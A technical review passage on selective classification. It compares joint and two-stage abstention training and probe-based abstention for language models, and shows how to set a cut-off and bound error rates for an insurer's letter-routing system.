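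Once the rule withholds the long claims, they have no effect on the loss, so the model never learns to predict 40. Changing only the model or only the rule doesn't help. The average loss stays at 50, although a model trained on all the claims would reach zero. The rule treats claims that are impossible to predict the same way as claims the model has not yet learned to predict.

With a smooth joint loss, the effect is milder. The factor exp(r) weakens the training signal from withheld inputs without removing it.

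### The image experiments

Mao and colleagues compared the approaches on three sets of small images. They used ResNet-34 for SVHN and CIFAR-10, and WRN-28-10, a wider network with 28 layers, for CIFAR-100. The table gives the average abstention loss over three runs, in percent. The two-stage extra-class results come from their score-based paper, which used the same networks and penalties for abstaining. The last row is the loss from withholding every answer.

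| Method | SVHN (c = 0.03) | CIFAR-10 (c = 0.05) | CIFAR-100 (c = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, extra class, cross-entropy | 1.61 | 4.48 | 10.40 |
| Joint, extra class, generalised cross-entropy | 2.16 | 3.62 | 14.99 |
| Joint, separate score, mean absolute error | 2.22 | 3.64 | 14.99 |
| Two-stage, separate score | 0.94 | 3.31 | 9.23 |
| Two-stage, extra class | 0.93 | 3.22 | 9.54 |
| Always abstain | 3.00 | 5.00 | 15.00 |

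The two-stage scheme with a separate score has a lower loss than every joint method on every dataset. Its loss is 42% lower than that of the best joint method on SVHN, 9% lower on CIFAR-10 and 11% lower on CIFAR-100. The standard deviations are at most 0.10 percentage points, so chance variation between runs can't explain the ranking. The two versions of the two-stage scheme perform about equally well, as expected from their nearly identical losses.

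Two of the three joint methods in the CIFAR-100 comparison almost certainly failed to train, so beating them is little evidence about joint training that works. Each has a loss of 14.99%, almost exactly the loss from abstaining on every image. If all the answers they gave were right, each answered about 7 images in 10,000.

The weak training signal from generalised cross-entropy explains its failure more directly than its consistency bound does. Mao and colleagues link the failure to this bound, which gets looser as the number of classes grows, but a loose bound doesn't make a network fail. Generalised cross-entropy, as used here, lies between ordinary cross-entropy and the mean absolute error. When the true class has a probability of 0.01, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is about 0.04 in magnitude, compared with 0.99 for ordinary cross-entropy.

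The trap that Li and colleagues describe could make matters worse with a separate score. While the classifier is still guessing, its mean absolute error is about 0.99, so the best score is ½ · ln(0.15/0.99), or −0.94. The system then withholds every answer, and exp(r) reduces an already weak signal to 39% of its size.

The CIFAR-10 results come with a breakdown into selective risk and the fraction withheld, which allows a check:

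| Method | Selective risk | Withheld | Loss from these parts | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, extra class, cross-entropy | 4.30% | 25.99% | 4.48% | 4.48% |
| Joint, extra class, generalised cross-entropy | 3.08% | 28.27% | 3.62% | 3.62% |
| Joint, separate score, mean absolute error | 3.54% | 17.21% | 3.79% | 3.64% |
| Two-stage, separate score | 2.69% | 22.83% | 3.22% | 3.31% |

The figures in the last two rows are inconsistent. The two-stage parts give a loss of 3.22%, which is the figure reported for the two-stage extra-class system, so these parts may belong to that system. The two-stage scheme does better with either set of numbers.

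A more serious gap is that the experiments don't test a confidence threshold on the same frozen classifier. Mao and colleagues left it out because Cao and coauthors had found thresholds inferior to the extra-class form. But that finding doesn't show how well a threshold would work on this classifier, which was trained with ordinary cross-entropy and may be more accurate than the jointly trained ones.

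Results from another paper suggest that the threshold could have done well. In *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), a plain softmax threshold on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 6.79% error rate has a selective risk of 2.89% at 90% coverage. With c = 0.05, its abstention loss is 0.9 × 2.89% + 0.1 × 5% = 3.10%, lower than the two-stage scheme's 3.31%. The networks and training differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive. However, Mao and colleagues set c close to the lowest error rate they expected, which suggests that their classifier had an error rate nearer 5%, and a threshold should normally do better on a more accurate classifier.

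The experiments support training in two stages over the joint losses tested, but they don't show that the learned score was responsible for the advantage. Mao and colleagues believe the difference arises because cross-entropy is easier to optimise, which is an advantage of the first stage.

### Where the gains from joint training come from

Other joint methods have done better against thresholds. SelectiveNet, from 2019, is a network with three outputs that share most of their layers. One predicts the class, and another produces an abstention score. The loss is the selective risk plus a penalty for missing a chosen coverage. The third output predicts the class for every input, so that the shared layers keep learning from all the data, including inputs the network currently rejects.

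*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds an "abstain" class and treats the network's probabilities as bets. The loss is −ln(o · p_y + p_abstain). The bet on the true class is multiplied by the odds o, the bet on "abstain" is returned unchanged, and all other bets are lost. Higher odds make the network more willing to answer.

*Self-Adaptive Training* also adds an extra class, and it uses the network's own predictions as training targets. Its CIFAR-10 table, which takes the figures for older methods from their original papers, lets readers separate two kinds of improvement, making fewer errors in total and catching more of them by abstaining. All numbers below are percentages of all images, at 90% coverage.

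| Method | Errors before abstaining | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 6.79 | 4.19 | 2.60 |
| SelectiveNet | 6.79 | 4.60 | 2.19 |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12 | 4.15 | 1.97 |
| *Self-Adaptive Training* | 6.05 | 4.31 | 1.74 |

Deep Gamblers leaves 0.63 points fewer errors than the softmax threshold, although it catches slightly fewer. Its advantage comes entirely from a classifier that makes fewer errors before abstaining, as does most of the advantage of *Self-Adaptive Training*. SelectiveNet seems to be an exception, but its figure for errors before abstaining is identical to the plain classifier's, down to the standard deviation. That figure may not be a separate measurement, in which case it can't show how much of SelectiveNet's result comes from the classifier and how much from abstaining.

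Feng and coauthors reached the same conclusion in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023). They traced the gains of learned-abstention methods to a classifier that generalises better, and found that the abstention scores were inferior. They got better results when they kept the jointly trained network but replaced its abstention score with a softmax threshold.

*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (February 2026) repeats this test and adds a method, SYNC, for which the earlier result only partly holds. SYNC is SelectiveNet with an extra loss term that pulls the abstention score towards the softmax confidence. The table gives each network's selective risk (%) at 70% coverage, both with its own score and with a softmax threshold. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

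| Network | CIFAR-100, own / softmax | ImageNet-100, own / softmax | Stanford Cars, own / softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 12.1 / 8.9 | 8.3 / 8.5 | 23.7 / 23.1 |
| Deep Gamblers | 16.1 / 9.0 | 18.9 / 9.6 | 26.2 / 23.0 |
| SYNC | 10.0 / 8.6 | 7.3 / 9.0 | 22.7 / 23.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the softmax threshold is better for all three. For Deep Gamblers, it is better everywhere. On ImageNet-100, the Deep Gamblers network's own score hardly ranks the images. The network's error rate is 20.8% when it answers for every image and still 17.5% when it answers for only a tenth of them.

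The paper attributes SelectiveNet's weakness at low coverage to memorisation. The classifier makes few errors on training data it has memorised, so the abstention score has few errors to learn from. This problem is inherent in joint training, because the classifier and the abstention score learn from the same images. With a frozen classifier, the abstention score can avoid it by learning from labels that record whether the classifier is correct on new images.

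SYNC's own score beats the softmax by 1.6 percentage points on ImageNet-100, and it also beats the softmax thresholds on the other two networks. A learned score can therefore improve on the softmax for large, varied image collections, at least when it starts from the softmax. The second stage can also start from the softmax by taking the classifier's confidence as an input.

The evidence that joint training produces better classifiers is less consistent in this comparison. On ImageNet-100, the plain network has an error rate of 21.8% at full coverage, and the three joint methods have 20.2% to 21.1%. On CIFAR-100, the plain network has 22.3%. Deep Gamblers has 21.7% in one table and 22.4% in another, so its gain there may just be variation between experiments. The paper reports the plain network's error only at full coverage, so it does not show how a softmax threshold on that network would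 compare with the joint methods.

Someone with a frozen classifier can't get the part of the gain that comes from making fewer errors. Someone who can retrain can get it without joint training, by making the classifier more accurate and adding abstention afterwards. For example, Feng and coauthors added an entropy term to the training loss, which improved the results of several methods when a softmax threshold was used to decide when to abstain. Users of most language models can't do either kind of retraining.

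## Evidence from language models

When the frozen model writes text, many answers may be right. Mohri and colleagues therefore replace the true class y with a set of acceptable outputs, and a judge has to decide whether each of the model's texts belongs in that set.

People judge answers slowly, as the rewriting task showed, but a program can judge short factual answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) matched answers against lists of known names for each person, place or title. Two annotators then reread 500 of the models' high-confidence answers that the program had marked wrong, and confirmed that 493 were wrong.

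A second language model can also judge whether answers are right. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and compared its verdicts with human ones on 300 answers. The model and the humans agreed on 273. In 25 of the other 27, the model marked a right answer as wrong, and it accepted a wrong answer only once.

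A grader that rejects right answers makes every system look worse than it is. It distorts comparisons less, since it made this mistake at a similar rate, 8 or 9 times in 100, for each of the three kinds of model checked. Training an abstention score on its labels is riskier when c is small. If the true conditional error is 0.02 and the grader rejects 8% of right answers, the error rate in the labels is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08, or about 0.10. With c = 0.05, a system using the trained score would withhold answers it should give.

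### The sentence-rewriting experiment

Mohri and colleagues had 2,000 hand-labelled rewrites from one frozen model, 220 of them wrong. They randomly split the rewrites into 1,500 for training the abstention score and 500 for testing it, and did this four times so that each rewrite was in the test set once.

With their score and c = 0.07, the model answered 90.6% of the test cases, and about 5.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with 11% without abstention. A perfect score would withhold only wrong rewrites and could reach 5% error at 93.6% coverage, which is roughly the share of right rewrites (0.89) divided by the required accuracy (0.95).

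Two confidence thresholds served as baselines for this method. One used the rewriting model's own score for its output. The other used a score from the same kind of fine-tuned language model that produces the method's abstention score, but trained with ordinary cross-entropy to predict "yes" or "no". The cross-entropy score did better, but reached an error rate of about 5.1% only at 64.4% coverage.

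In a test set of 500, with about 55 wrong rewrites, these percentages correspond to the following counts:

| Score | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their loss | 453 | 23 | 47 | 15 |
| Cross-entropy | 322 | 16 | 178 | 139 |

The 5.1% error rate over all four test sets has a 95% margin of about one percentage point, so chance can't explain the drop from 11%. The gap between the two learned scores is much less certain. The cross-entropy score needed a threshold, which the team fitted on half of each test set and tested on the other half. Each half has only about 28 wrong rewrites. At 64% coverage, one more wrong rewrite with a high score adds 0.6 points to the error rate, so two or three more by chance can force the threshold up and greatly reduce coverage. The team's own score mostly didn't need this step because its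 cut-off is at zero.

The two scores differed in the model output they used as well as in the training loss. For cross-entropy, the team ranked rewrites by the raw logit of "yes", while their own score used its softmax probability. The logit does not account for how strongly the model favours "no", so the two can rank rewrites differently.

The gap also shrinks when measured in abstention loss. At c = 0.07, the loss is 0.906 × 0.051 + 0.094 × 0.07, or 0.053, for their score and 0.058 for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy might do better at another threshold. Withholding every answer gives a loss of 0.07, and withholding none gives 0.11. The experiment is good evidence that a second model can learn to find a text generator's mistakes from about 165 examples of them, but weak evidence that their particular training loss is the reason.

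### Comparing systems at the same coverage

A language model can also learn to say "I don't know" by itself, which is the counterpart of joint training. Papers on such models usually report a single number, which can be misleading, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers under 5% correctly, compared with 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also be 99% right on the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

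For a score with an adjustable threshold, we can plot the selective risk R(k) at every coverage k. The AURC, the measure from the image comparisons, is the area under this curve:

AURC = ∫₀¹ R(k) dk

If a system withholds at random, its risk is the same at every coverage, and the AURC equals the overall error rate. In the earlier example of letters from customers and brokers, the AURC would be 0.16. A score that always ranks customers' letters first lowers it to about 0.063.

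A model trained to abstain has only the one coverage it learned, rather than a risk-coverage curve. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the competing system's threshold so that both systems answer the same number of questions, then compare their selective risks.

### Answering better or abstaining better

At the same coverage, a system can have a lower risk because it gives fewer wrong answers in the first place or because it withholds more of them. Suppose the original model gets a fraction R₀ of N questions wrong. Some method then changes the model, adds abstention, or both. The number of wrong answers left is R₀N, minus the answers it corrected, plus the right answers it broke, minus the wrong answers it withheld. Dividing by the kN questions still answered gives

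R(k) = R₀/k − A − ((1 − k)/k) · D

Zhang and colleagues define answering ability (A) as the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by kN. They define distinguishing ability (D) as the fraction of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. A is zero for a frozen model.

They applied the formula to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives a model +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for abstaining. They compared it with thresholds on three confidence scores from the starting model, before TruthRL training. The first score is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. The second, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, is computed by sampling ten more answers, grouping those that mean the same, and taking −Σ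 pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. It is zero if all ten agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets about 39.8% of TriviaQA's trivia questions wrong (R₀). After training with TruthRL, it answers 72.7% of the questions (k), so R₀/k is 54.7% and (1 − k)/k is 0.376.

| Method | A | D | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 6.1% | 86.2% | 16.2% |
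| Semantic entropy | 0 | 86.8% | 22.1% |
| Average log-probability | 0 | 43.8% | 38.3% |

TruthRL has a lower risk than semantic entropy entirely because its answers are better. It is very slightly worse at choosing which ones to withhold. Withholding by log-probability is barely better than withholding at random, for which D would be 39.8%. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the words of the answer probably follow almost automatically, even when the reasoning is wrong.

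The same pattern appears across three models and three question sets. D averages 59.5% for the log-probability, 74.8% for P(True), 84.6% for semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL. A is positive for TruthRL in all nine cases and averages 5.1 percentage points. Feng and coauthors earlier traced the gains of jointly trained image classifiers to the same source.

### Probes on hidden states

Semantic entropy needs ten extra answers per question. A probe, a small second-stage model that reads the frozen model's hidden features, is much cheaper to run. In a language model, the features at each word are called its hidden state. Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression on the hidden state z at the last word:

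probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

The weights w and the constant b are learned from labels marking whether the model's own answers are correct. The resulting score, combined with a threshold, is about the simplest way to decide when a language model should abstain.

A probe can also run while the model is still writing. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer probe to predict, at every word of a solution to a mathematics problem, whether the final answer would be right. The system stops as soon as the predicted probability of a right answer falls below a limit. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a limit of 0.9 corresponds to c = 0.1.

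The small model Phi-3 answered 16% of competition problems correctly. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct. Probes that read only the question reached 34% at best. Fine-tuning the model to output an "abstain" marker, or asking it whether it could solve the problem, often did no better than answering everything. A probe trained on school mathematics worked nearly as well on the competition problems as one trained on those problems.

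Part of that lead comes from the probe being able to decide later than the competing methods, which used either the question alone or at most the first 100 words or word fragments of the solution. The comparison supports reading the hidden states while the model works, but it doesn't show how a probe on the finished solution would compare.

### Training for accuracy first

If training a model to abstain helps mainly by improving its answers, it should be possible to train for accuracy alone and add abstention afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this approach TAPS. They train the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then freeze it and withhold answers whose confidence score falls below a threshold.

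The tests of TAPS used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at greater length. The models had to answer questions from memory. The questions came from Natural Questions (searches typed into Google), PopQA (facts about often obscure people and things) and TriviaQA. TAPS was compared with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO, which all train a model to abstain. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the original model got the question right. UCPO is a variant of TruthRL that recomputes the reward for abstaining during training.

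The table gives selective risk in percent, averaged over the nine pairs of model and question set. Within each row, all systems have the same coverage as the method trained to abstain. The TruthRL row shows the average of three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Untouched model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
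| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 27.4 | 31.4 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

On average, TAPS scores 8.1 points higher than R-Tuning, 1.5 higher than TruthRL and 9.4 higher than UCPO. The lead over TruthRL comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, where it is 5 points. On the other two models, TAPS is 0.3 points behind on average. It wins only 17 of the 27 individual comparisons with TruthRL. With semantic entropy instead of the probe, its average lead over TruthRL is 0.2 points, which is close to a tie.

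The middle column is the relevant one for someone who can't retrain the model. A probe on the unmodified model beats two of the three training methods, but its risk is 3.9 points higher than TruthRL's. The formula indicates that TruthRL's advantage lies in its answers, and if so, no abstention score can close that gap by much.

One clear advantage of thresholds is that they respond to the abstention cost, c. A reward of q for abstaining, with +1 for right and −1 for wrong answers, corresponds to c = (1 − q)/2, so the three versions of TruthRL had c = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Coverage should rise steeply as c increases, but Qwen2.5 answered 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% of the questions on TriviaQA, and Llama's coverage on PopQA fell from 45.5% to 38.2%. A threshold on top of TruthRL can lower its coverage but can't recover answers that the model never wrote.

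### Refitting after further training

Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, but it often worsened the confidence scores. On Llama, the log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy frequently distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less well after training. The probe's scores worsened less, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to fitting a new probe for each trained model.

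Such training changes both the hidden features and some of the answers, so a probe, like any score computed from those features, needs refitting afterward with new correctness labels. Zhang and colleagues fitted their probes on the same training questions they had used to improve the model, so fresh questions might have given better probes.

Refitting a probe after fine-tuning doesn't always restore its earlier performance. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) fitted the same kind of probe before and after fine-tuning a model that answers questions about images, with the threshold set so that no correct answer was lost on a calibration set. The probe fitted before fine-tuning raised the share of unanswerable questions that the system declined to answer by 11.4 percentage points, and the one fitted afterward raised it by 7.3. The second probe was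 trained on questions also used in the fine-tuning, so either the changed model or the reused data could explain the smaller gain.

### Errors made with high confidence

Huang and colleagues are much more pessimistic about adding abstention after training. They compared five base models, trained only to continue text, with versions their makers trained further as assistants, using 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its word probabilities was at least 0.95. The assistants gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers as the base models. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768.

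They then tried to weed out these errors by withholding the least certain fifth of the confident answers. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. A perfect score would have reached 93% and 92%. In terms of the earlier formula, D was 38% for Mistral and 48% for Qwen, when withholding at random would have given about 25%. (The AURC figures printed beside these results can't be right. Random withholding should give Mistral an AURC of 0.254, its overall error rate, and the paper has 0.508.)

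These gains of 3.1 and 5.5 points are small mainly because the answers tested had already been filtered. Mistral answered 42% of all questions correctly. Accepting only answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more raised its accuracy to about 75%, at a coverage of about 25%. A second round of filtering by similar signals then added 3.1 points. Zhang and colleagues instead filtered all of the answers, including the many that were easy to recognise as doubtful.

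The choice of which answers to evaluate also explains most of the conflicting findings on semantic entropy. Agreement between repeated samples is a useful signal when the samples differ on some questions, but it provides almost no signal among confident answers, because the model repeats its mistakes. When Huang and colleagues sampled again, Mistral repeated about 68% of its confident errors, and agreement had an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing. The choice of answers may not be the whole explanation, because the models in the October study also reasoned before answering, while Mistral and Qwen answered immediately.

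Huang and colleagues describe their result as a ceiling for any method applied after training, but that test used only signals from the model's output probabilities. In the same paper, they also fitted probes to the hidden states of Mistral models on confident answers, half of them right and half wrong. The probes had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.82, compared with 0.69 for the best output signal on a similar mixture.

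If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, we estimate that a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would raise Mistral's accuracy on confident answers from 74.6% to about 83% at 80% coverage. Under the same assumption, the best output signal would reach 79.6%, two percentage points more than it achieved, so the estimate for the probe is probably also too high. A learned score should still recover a good part of what the output signals miss.

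### Which right answers are lost

Two systems with the same accuracy can fail on different questions, and someone who already relies on a model may care about the answers it used to get right. Zhang counted those answers individually for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about images. The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 designed to be unanswerable, because the right option was missing or because the options or the image didn't fit the question. Every question included "none of the above" as an option, and choosing it counted as abstaining.

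The frozen-model method, ReFrain, uses a linear probe on the logits of the first word to predict whether a question is answerable. If the probe's score is too low, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang compared ReFrain with two methods that train the model further. Plain refusal training fine-tunes the model on examples of abstaining, and CLIP-UP EmbLoRA also gives it a signal of how well the image and text match.

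| System | Unanswerable questions declined | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before adding abstention | 54.6% | – | – |
| Probe, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Probe, 0.5% losses allowed in calibration | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Probe, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Plain refusal training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

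EmbLoRA lost 62 correct answers on answerable questions but corrected 41 others, so its accuracy on them fell by only 0.4 points. The probe lost 8 answers in all. Of the 57 new correct answers the model had learned from the earlier fine-tuning, EmbLoRA kept 40 and the probe kept 55. The probe was clearly the better method in this comparison, since it was also better at declining unanswerable questions.

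Plain refusal training is harder to judge because it declines far more. With a looser threshold, the probe declines 82.9% of the unanswerable questions and loses 70 right answers. A straight line between that result and the one at the default threshold suggests that the probe would lose about 180 right answers at 87.5%. Refusal training loses 140 at that rate and also corrects 33 wrong answers, which the probe cannot do because it leaves the model unchanged. On a separate set of science diagrams, refusal training declined 71% of the unanswerable questions and the probe 66%. The probe lost none of the 836 right answers there, while refusal training lost 4 but corrected 5 wrong ones.

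The unanswerable questions also affect which scores look good. Two scores trained to predict whether an answer is right did so with AUROCs above 0.90, but they declined only 58% and 67% of the unanswerable questions when calibration allowed 0.5% losses. The test doesn't count withholding a wrong answer to an answerable question as a success, although this would reduce the abstention loss by 1 − c. Every question in the other two studies has an answer, so a probe for answerability would have had no unanswerable questions to detect.

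Abstention training improved the answers in the October study but made them worse here. The models' starting points are a likelier reason than the different questions, which don't explain the contrast because both results concern answerable questions. TruthRL began with models that had no training on those question sets, so the training had many wrong answers to correct. Zhang's model had already gone through three rounds of training on the same answerable questions before refusal training began.

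## From an abstention cost to a limit on errors

People who use a classifier often find a limit easier to state than an abstention cost. The insurer may want at most 1% errors among the answers its system gives, or it may have a clerk who can read only 1,500 letters a day. It can pursue either goal without new training by choosing a cut-off on the abstention score. But a limit on errors requires evidence, because a cut-off that meets the limit on one set of labelled letters may not meet it on future ones.

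### Three goals, one rule

Franc and colleagues showed that the best rule for a fixed classifier is a threshold on the conditional error e(x), whether the user sets a cost c, a minimum coverage or a maximum selective risk λ. Each of these settings determines the threshold differently.

With a fixed abstention cost c, the threshold on e(x) is c. With a minimum coverage, the system answers inputs in order of increasing e(x) until it reaches that coverage. With a maximum selective risk λ, it answers in the same order for as long as the average e(x) of the answered inputs is at most λ. It can therefore answer some inputs with e(x) above λ, because those with e(x) below λ lower the average.

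Suppose the insurer sets λ = 0.02 for its four kinds of letter. The printed forms add 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 to the allowance, and the typed letters use 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. The remaining 0.001 allows the insurer to answer 3.6% of the handwritten letters, chosen at random, because each uses 0.28. The table compares this limit with other goals, using the insurer's prices of 40 euros for an error and 2 euros for a referral.

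| Goal | Letters answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Equivalent c | Cost per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.05 | printed, typed | 85% | 1.9% | 0.05 | €0.94 |
| Risk at most 1% | printed | 60% | 1.0% | 0.01 to 0.04 | €1.04 |
| Risk at most 2% | printed, typed, 3.6% of handwritten | 85.4% | 2.0% | 0.30 | €0.98 |
| Coverage at least 90% | printed, typed, half of handwritten | 90% | 3.4% | 0.30 | €1.44 |

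A limit of 2% makes the system answer some letters that it gets wrong 30% of the time, because the easy letters leave part of the allowance unused. At the insurer's prices, answering such a letter costs 12 euros on average and referring it costs 2. An insurer that knows its prices can avoid this by keeping the limit and also never answering when e(x) is above c.

### Choosing the cost

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to quantify how bad a mistake or a handover is. One way to find the abstention cost c is to ask how many abstentions someone would accept to prevent one error. If the answer is 20, c is 1/20.

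People may find it easier to choose between concrete outcomes. Out of 10,000 letters, answering the typed letters as well as the printed forms saves 2,500 referrals and adds 100 errors. A manager who agrees to this values an error at no more than 25 referrals, so c is at least 0.04. Answering the handwritten letters too would save another 1,000 referrals and add 300 errors. If the manager refuses, c is at most 0.30. These two decisions settle how to handle all but the policy-number letters, which the system should refer at any c between 0.04 and 0.30.

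Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, also consider the cost hard to choose and recommend fixing the rejection rate instead. Their models predict a whole range of outcomes rather than a class, but the method also works for classifiers. Setting the rate requires no correctness labels, only a sample of inputs to show how often the score falls below each cut-off. With N inputs, the error in the rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the clerk can read 15% of the post, the insurer can set the cut-off from a few thousand unlabelled letters.

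If the insurer fixes the rejection rate, it doesn't have to assign a cost to a referral, but it still has to compare the costs of different errors. *MOBA* (2019) notes that earlier methods of this kind still require these costs or their ratio. If errors differ in severity, the insurer can replace the error indicator in training with the actual cost of each error.

Withholding can also cost more for some classes than for others. Let a be the cost of withholding an answer on a complaint, b the cost of withholding one on a claim, and f the cost of misrouting a claim, with an overlooked complaint costing 1. Formulas in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) then give these rules:

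- Give the answer "claim" if the probability of a complaint is below b/(1 + b − a).
- Give the answer "complaint" if the probability of a claim is below a/(f + a − b).

With f = 0.1 and a = b = 0.05, the limits are 0.05 and 0.50. If delay is worse for complaints, so that a = 0.08 and b = 0.04, the limits become 0.042 and 0.57. The system should then answer "claim" slightly less often and "complaint" more often.

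### One score for several costs

With the logistic loss, the best score is r(x) = ln(c/e(x)). At a new cost c′, the system should answer when e(x) is below c′, which is the same as

r(x) > ln(c/c′)

Changing the cost from c to c′ moves the cut-off from 0 to ln(c/c′) but does not change the score. For a score trained at c = 0.05, the cut-off for c′ = 0.02 is ln 2.5, or +0.92, so the system answers only printed forms (+1.61). For c′ = 0.40 the cut-off is −2.08, and the system also answers typed letters (+0.22) and handwritten ones (−1.79). The best rule at each cost makes the same decisions.

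The formula also works when c varies between inputs. If a long letter takes the clerk three times as long to read, its abstention cost is 0.15 and its cut-off is ln(0.05/0.15), about −1.10.

All of this assumes a perfect fit. Suppose the score can only rise or fall steadily with the length of a letter. Half of the letters are short, 48% are medium and 2% are long, with conditional errors of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.90 respectively. At c = 0.05, the best such score rises with length. Using it to withhold the short letters lowers the average loss by 0.025, while withholding the long letters would lower it by only 0.017.

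At c = 0.20, the system should answer the short letters and abstain on the long ones. No cut-off on the old score can do this, because the long letters have the highest scores. The best cut-off answers every letter, with an average loss of 0.073. A refitted score that falls with length lowers the average loss to 0.059.

Refitting helps here because the family has the wrong shape. It doesn't help if the score can take any value for each group of letters but must be the same for every letter within a group. The best score for each group is then ln(c/ē), where ē is the group's average error, and the formula for the new cut-off is still exact.

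Franc and colleagues avoid choosing a cost in training. One of their methods predicts the classifier's loss by minimising the squared error. Another compares labelled cases in pairs and minimises the average of

ℓᵢ · ln(1 + exp(s(xⱼ) − s(xᵢ)))

where ℓᵢ is 1 if the classifier got case i wrong and 0 otherwise, and s is an uncertainty score. The loss pushes wrong answers above other answers in the ranking. For two inputs x and z, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives s(x) − s(z) = ln(e(x)/e(z)), so the best s is ln e(x) plus any constant. That is the logistic abstention score with its sign reversed and the cost left out.

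### Testing one cut-off

Consistency bounds were far too loose to establish the insurer's error rate, but the insurer can bound that rate directly by counting errors on fresh letters. These letters must not have been used to develop the classifier or the abstention score, and they must be drawn independently from the same post that the system will handle.

Suppose the insurer fixes a cut-off beforehand, and the system answers n of the fresh letters and gets k of those wrong. Given n, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the true selective risk, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves. The exact upper limit b, known as the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

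Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

If there are no errors among 300 accepted letters, this becomes (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = δ. With δ = 0.05, b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of 300 correct answers in a row would be 4.9%.

The 95% describes the procedure. If many insurers each tested a cut-off this way, at least 95% of them would get an upper limit at or above their true selective risk.

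Each error in the sample raises the number of accepted letters needed to prove a limit of 1%, from 299 with no errors to 473 with one and 628 with two. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 300 letters, so the insurer should plan for a larger sample. Withheld letters don't count towards n, so at 60% coverage the insurer has to label about 500 letters to get 300 accepted ones.

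The choice of bound matters a great deal when error rates are small. *COIN* (2025), a question-answering method, offers a formula that takes less computation. It is based on Hoeffding's inequality and adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. For no errors in 300, the resulting bound is 7.1% instead of 1.0%.

The insurer can also fix the cut-off's rank instead of its value. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) proves that the exact limit still holds if the cut-off is the score of, say, the 301st-highest letter and the test uses the 300 letters above it. No two scores can be tied, and the rank must not depend on the correctness labels. Fixing the rank guarantees a sample of the planned size even when the insurer doesn't know the coverage in advance.

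### Trying several cut-offs

If the insurer tests 20 cut-offs and keeps the one with the highest coverage that passes, it may keep one that passed by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, tests each cut-off at δ/20. The chance that any cut-off passes wrongly is then at most δ, because it can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. With no errors in 300 accepted letters, the correction raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1.0% to 2.0%. Proving a limit of 1% takes 597 accepted letters without an error, instead of 299.

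Doubling the sample for 20 cut-offs is a moderate increase, and the increase grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of cut-offs. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies a system for restoring industrial images, splits δ between two error measures. Removing this split lowered the largest bound by about one percentage point and didn't turn any failed certificate into a pass.

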